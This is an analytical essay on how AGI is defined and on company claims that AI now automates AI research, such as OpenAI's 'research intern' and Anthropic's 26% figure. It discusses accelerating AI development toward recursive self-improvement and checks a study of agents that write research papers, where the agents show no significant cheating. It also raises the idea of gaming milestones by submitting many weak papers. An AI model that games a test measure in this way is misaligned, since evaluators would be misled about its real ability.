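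A system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every desk job but cannot control a robot would be an AGI by the Institute's standard, but it would fail the second Metaculus question because it could not build the car. A system that passes all the tests in the first Metaculus question but forgets everything between sessions is "weakly general", yet it can score at most 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

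Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that deducting only ten points for having no lasting memory is too lenient. The size of the deduction affects how close a system appears to be to AGI, but not whether it qualifies, since that requires full marks in everything. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the score is an arithmetic mean and proposes an alternative. With a geometric mean, for instance, a single zero makes the total zero, so GPT-5 would score 0% instead of 57%. The 57% should therefore not be read as "57% of the way to AGI".

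Definitions also affect forecasts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a survey in which experts' median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both questions were about what would be feasible, and jobs consist of tasks, so the definitions differ far less than the dates do. Part of the 69-year gap probably comes from how people react to the wording.

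Some disputes about AGI are about facts, not just the meaning of the word. Two people can agree that GPT-5 stored no long-term memories and still disagree about whether it was an AGI, and more testing would not help them. If they both accept the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but disagree about how a newer model would score on memory, a test can settle their disagreement. Asking both people which results they expect from a particular system is a quick way to tell the two cases apart. If they expect the same results but disagree about whether the system is an AGI, they disagree only about the word.

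### Judging the definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes a framework called DAF-AGI, which rates definitions of AGI instead of AI systems. It asks how well a definition would let independent evaluators decide whether a given system is an AGI. Each definition gets a rating of high, partial or low on five criteria:

- Testability: would competent people agree on the outcome of a test?
- Breadth: must the system handle many kinds of task, chosen before anyone has seen its results?
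- Autonomy: does the definition state whether the system has to set its own goals? Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- Standard: whom or what must the system match, and at which tasks?
- Stability: will the same rule give comparable results in later years?

Aguilera Briones applies five kinds of definition to an invented but typical claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

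| What the definition counts | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, with a favourable choice of tasks |
| Ability to replace workers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Google DeepMind's levels of ability | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" |
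| Human mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learning unfamiliar tasks (the ARC-AGI puzzles) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

The definition most favourable to the claim has the worst ratings. The claim sounds convincing partly because it mentions the well-educated adult. That standard is demanding when it covers a whole range of abilities, but the claim counts only "many" tasks, which the claimant can choose. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can judge whether the claim is true or false until the claimant specifies the tasks and the rule for passing.

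A separate audit records who wrote a definition, what they gain from the result, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change it. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft shows why these details matter. Public reports indicate that under the 2019 terms, OpenAI made the initial decision about whether it had built AGI. In October 2025, the companies announced that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and that an independent panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached it. In April 2026, they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. Aguilera Briones warns against inferring motives from these changes, since the companies did not explain them.

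The ratings have had little testing. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, rated them and ran the demonstration, and nobody knows whether other evaluators would give the same ratings. Aguilera Briones describes the paper's case as a plausibility argument and discloses a professional interest in institutions adopting the framework. The verdicts also depend on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The last row of the table relies on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24% of the puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra's results on the newer ARC-AGI-3 are a good reason to repeat that assessment. The last two definitions have identical ratings, so the framework provides no basis for choosing between them.

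A high rating for testability can also be temporary. The first Metaculus question, for example, refers to the kind of Turing test used for the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019.

### OpenAI's research intern

AGI claims are mostly about the future, but companies already claim that AI does part of their own research. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set this goal in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days.

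The observable criterion is completing such tasks, but the definition doesn't specify a success rate. Its conditions are that the tasks are well defined and a person directs the work, with no limit on how much direction the person may give. If "can" means that the system has done this at least a few times, OpenAI's claim is easy to believe. A manager who hears "intern" probably expects to hand over a three-day task and usually get it back finished, and the evidence that the system is that reliable is much weaker.

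OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a researcher four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. If that proportion still held in October, when OpenAI put the success rate for such tasks at 35%, agents were finishing fewer than 18% of them without help. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the tasks where the classifier was uncertain. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, the published rates are too high.

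In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to the most widely reported figure. eWeek points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs for three days raises the figure by the same amount whether or not it produces anything useful. OpenAI cautions that it is uncertain how the measures that are easiest to collect relate to research progress.

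Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published its own assessment. The more basic problem is that OpenAI did not say what result would have counted as missing the goal. A falsifiable claim might be that the system completes at least half of the tasks that take researchers two to four days, with at most an hour of human help on each. Researchers who had not requested the work could judge the results of 200 randomly chosen tasks. Using a 95% confidence interval, 114 or more successes would support the claim and 86 or fewer would refute it.

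### Does Claude lead a quarter of Anthropic's research?

Anthropic's claim has a number and a clearer criterion. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure comes from a prototype index that uses Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (fully autonomous). At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads" by doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

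IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic arranged them in a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of which were the most specific kinds of task. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

The 26% figure is a sound estimate of how much work Claude leads only if the records represent the company's work, the task weights are sensible, and the Claude judge is accurate. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 matters most. Suppose Claude leads 10% of the work and collaborates on another 80%. If the judge wrongly counts a fifth of the collaborative work as led by Claude, the index rises by 16 points to 26%. A steady bias of this kind could not by itself explain a rise from less than 1%. But if Claude's role grew slightly in many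 tasks already near the boundary, they could all cross it within a few months, and the index would rise much faster than Claude's actual contribution.

People could test the figure by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's verdicts. If they rated 60 of 400 tasks at level 4, the rate would be 15%, with an interval of 12% to 19%, and Anthropic would have to withdraw the 26%. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic thinks other companies could produce the same index with outside validation. Until someone tests the figure, the defensible claim is that Claude models rate 26% of Anthropic's research work as led by Claude.

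### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

The 26% does not measure how much faster research has become. If it were a share of working time, and those tasks now took no time and nothing else changed, research would be only 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for speed, which is a sustained doubling, attributable to AI, in the pace of AI progress.

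"Attributable" requires a counterfactual, which is an estimate of how fast the company would have progressed over the same period without AI. Anthropic also gained staff and computing power, and these would have speeded up its research anyway. A simple way to separate the causes is

total speed-up = speed-up from AI × speed-up from everything else

Suppose a company progresses twice as fast as it did a year ago, and more computing power alone would have made it 1.25 times as fast. AI's contribution over the year is then 2 / 1.25, or 1.6. If AI was already making the company's research 1.2 times as fast a year ago, that research is now 1.2 × 1.6, or 1.92, times as fast as it would be without AI. So three natural ways to measure the company's speedup give 2, 1.6 and 1.92, and only the first reaches the threshold.

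More output at one stage of research is also poor evidence. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code as before, but that the real productivity gain is unclear and human review has become a bottleneck. If writing code used to take 30% of a project's time and is now eight times faster, the whole project is only about 1.36 times as fast.

No company can observe itself without AI, but several kinds of data would help:

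- Randomised tasks: Researchers do some tasks with AI and some without, as in METR's experiments with programmers. This measures time saved on tasks, which may not translate into better models.
- Staggered access: Some teams get a new model weeks before others. Teams share code and results, however, so the later ones benefit too.
- Interruptions: A company compares progress before and after it restricts a model. People switch to substitutes, which makes the effect look too small. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, its training experiments on Astra-class models used 59% less computing power the next week, but experiments on other models made up about 85% of the decline.
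- Other inputs: Records of staff and computing power help to estimate how much faster research would have become anyway.

Staff surveys are weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted from its own research that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

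Anthropic said in its next report, in August, that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR then studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. On 5 November, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR thought the August report understated the acceleration.

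The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks, based on her colleagues' report, that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

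Cotra may be right, but the published figures do not establish it. If the total speed-up is exactly twofold and AI caused more than half of the increase, AI alone made research between 1.5 and 2 times as fast. Her conclusion holds only if the total is larger, the comparison is with no AI at all, or the threshold only requires AI to be the main cause of a doubling. "Sustained" is also undefined. Anthropic could state, for example, that it will treat the threshold as crossed if its best estimate of AI's own contribution stays above twofold for six months. A claim to have crossed it would be false if the whole uncertainty interval for that contribution were below twofold.

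Outsiders cannot do this calculation. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that only evidence from inside companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development. But Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, explains why in quotes published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He considers the details commercially sensitive and fears they would show competitors how to speed up. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy. For now, the public evidence supports only the claim "may have crossed the threshold".

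### An independent test with two research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an agent can take an open question and produce a publishable paper without a person directing the research. Neither company's claim covers this ability. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables no longer resembles the data it was designed to handle.

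Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its running costs, additional computing power for experiments, and full access to the web. The original authors then graded its papers as if reviewing for a conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the other paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned good ideas after small, weak experiments. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. Kirgis and colleagues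 found no significant cheating, and the agents reported negative results honestly.

They also reran the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. The first agent had mostly used artificial changes in its data. This one found real data with the kind of change it was supposed to detect, but its paper had many of the same faults.

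Two failures in two attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 78%. The rerun adds less evidence than a third independent case would, because it used the same question. The low grades and similar faults are more informative than the count, but both questions came from one kind of research. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. No human team attempted the same questions in six days, so there is no human baseline. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They published the reviews so that others can check their interpretation, but withheld the logs and the agent's paper for the question that was still unpublished.

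The results are evidence against the claim that agents like these can reliably do a whole research project alone. They do not contradict OpenAI's weaker claim, which covers well-defined tasks under human direction. Before seeing any results, twelve of the collaborators made predictions, and their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Of the 11 who answered a question about engineering, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

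### Are loose milestones worth having?

A company could reply that "research intern" was a planning goal, and that nobody plans a year of research around a test of 200 tasks. Karnofsky (2024) makes a similar case for companies' early safety commitments in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He compares them to the first version of a product, released to be tried out and improved. Rigorous versions could take decades, so he suggests that critics pay less attention to vagueness and more to how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions they list. Aguilera Briones also accepts that a definition can be too vague to settle disputes and still be good enough to give people a shared vocabulary.

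Precise milestones can also mislead, because companies can aim at the measure instead of the ability it is meant to test. Suppose the milestone is that a conference accepts a paper written by AI. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many papers cheaply and report only the acceptances. If each weak paper has an independent 20% chance of acceptance, ten submissions give an 89% chance of at least one acceptance.

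The defence justifies setting vague goals, but not announcing that a company has reached them. A vague goal can guide a year of work without misleading anyone, but "we have reached it" is a capability claim that investors and governments may act on. If no result could have counted as missing the goal, they learn very little from the announcement. Karnofsky's argument also depends on companies making their commitments more precise as they learn, so it doesn't support a milestone that is still as vague when it is announced as it was a year earlier.

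A company can keep a loose goal and still agree on a precise test with outsiders some months before the deadline. The outsiders can publish the pass mark but keep the tasks secret to prevent gaming. Unpublished papers are a good source of tasks because researchers write new ones every year and a developer cannot train its model on unreleased answers.
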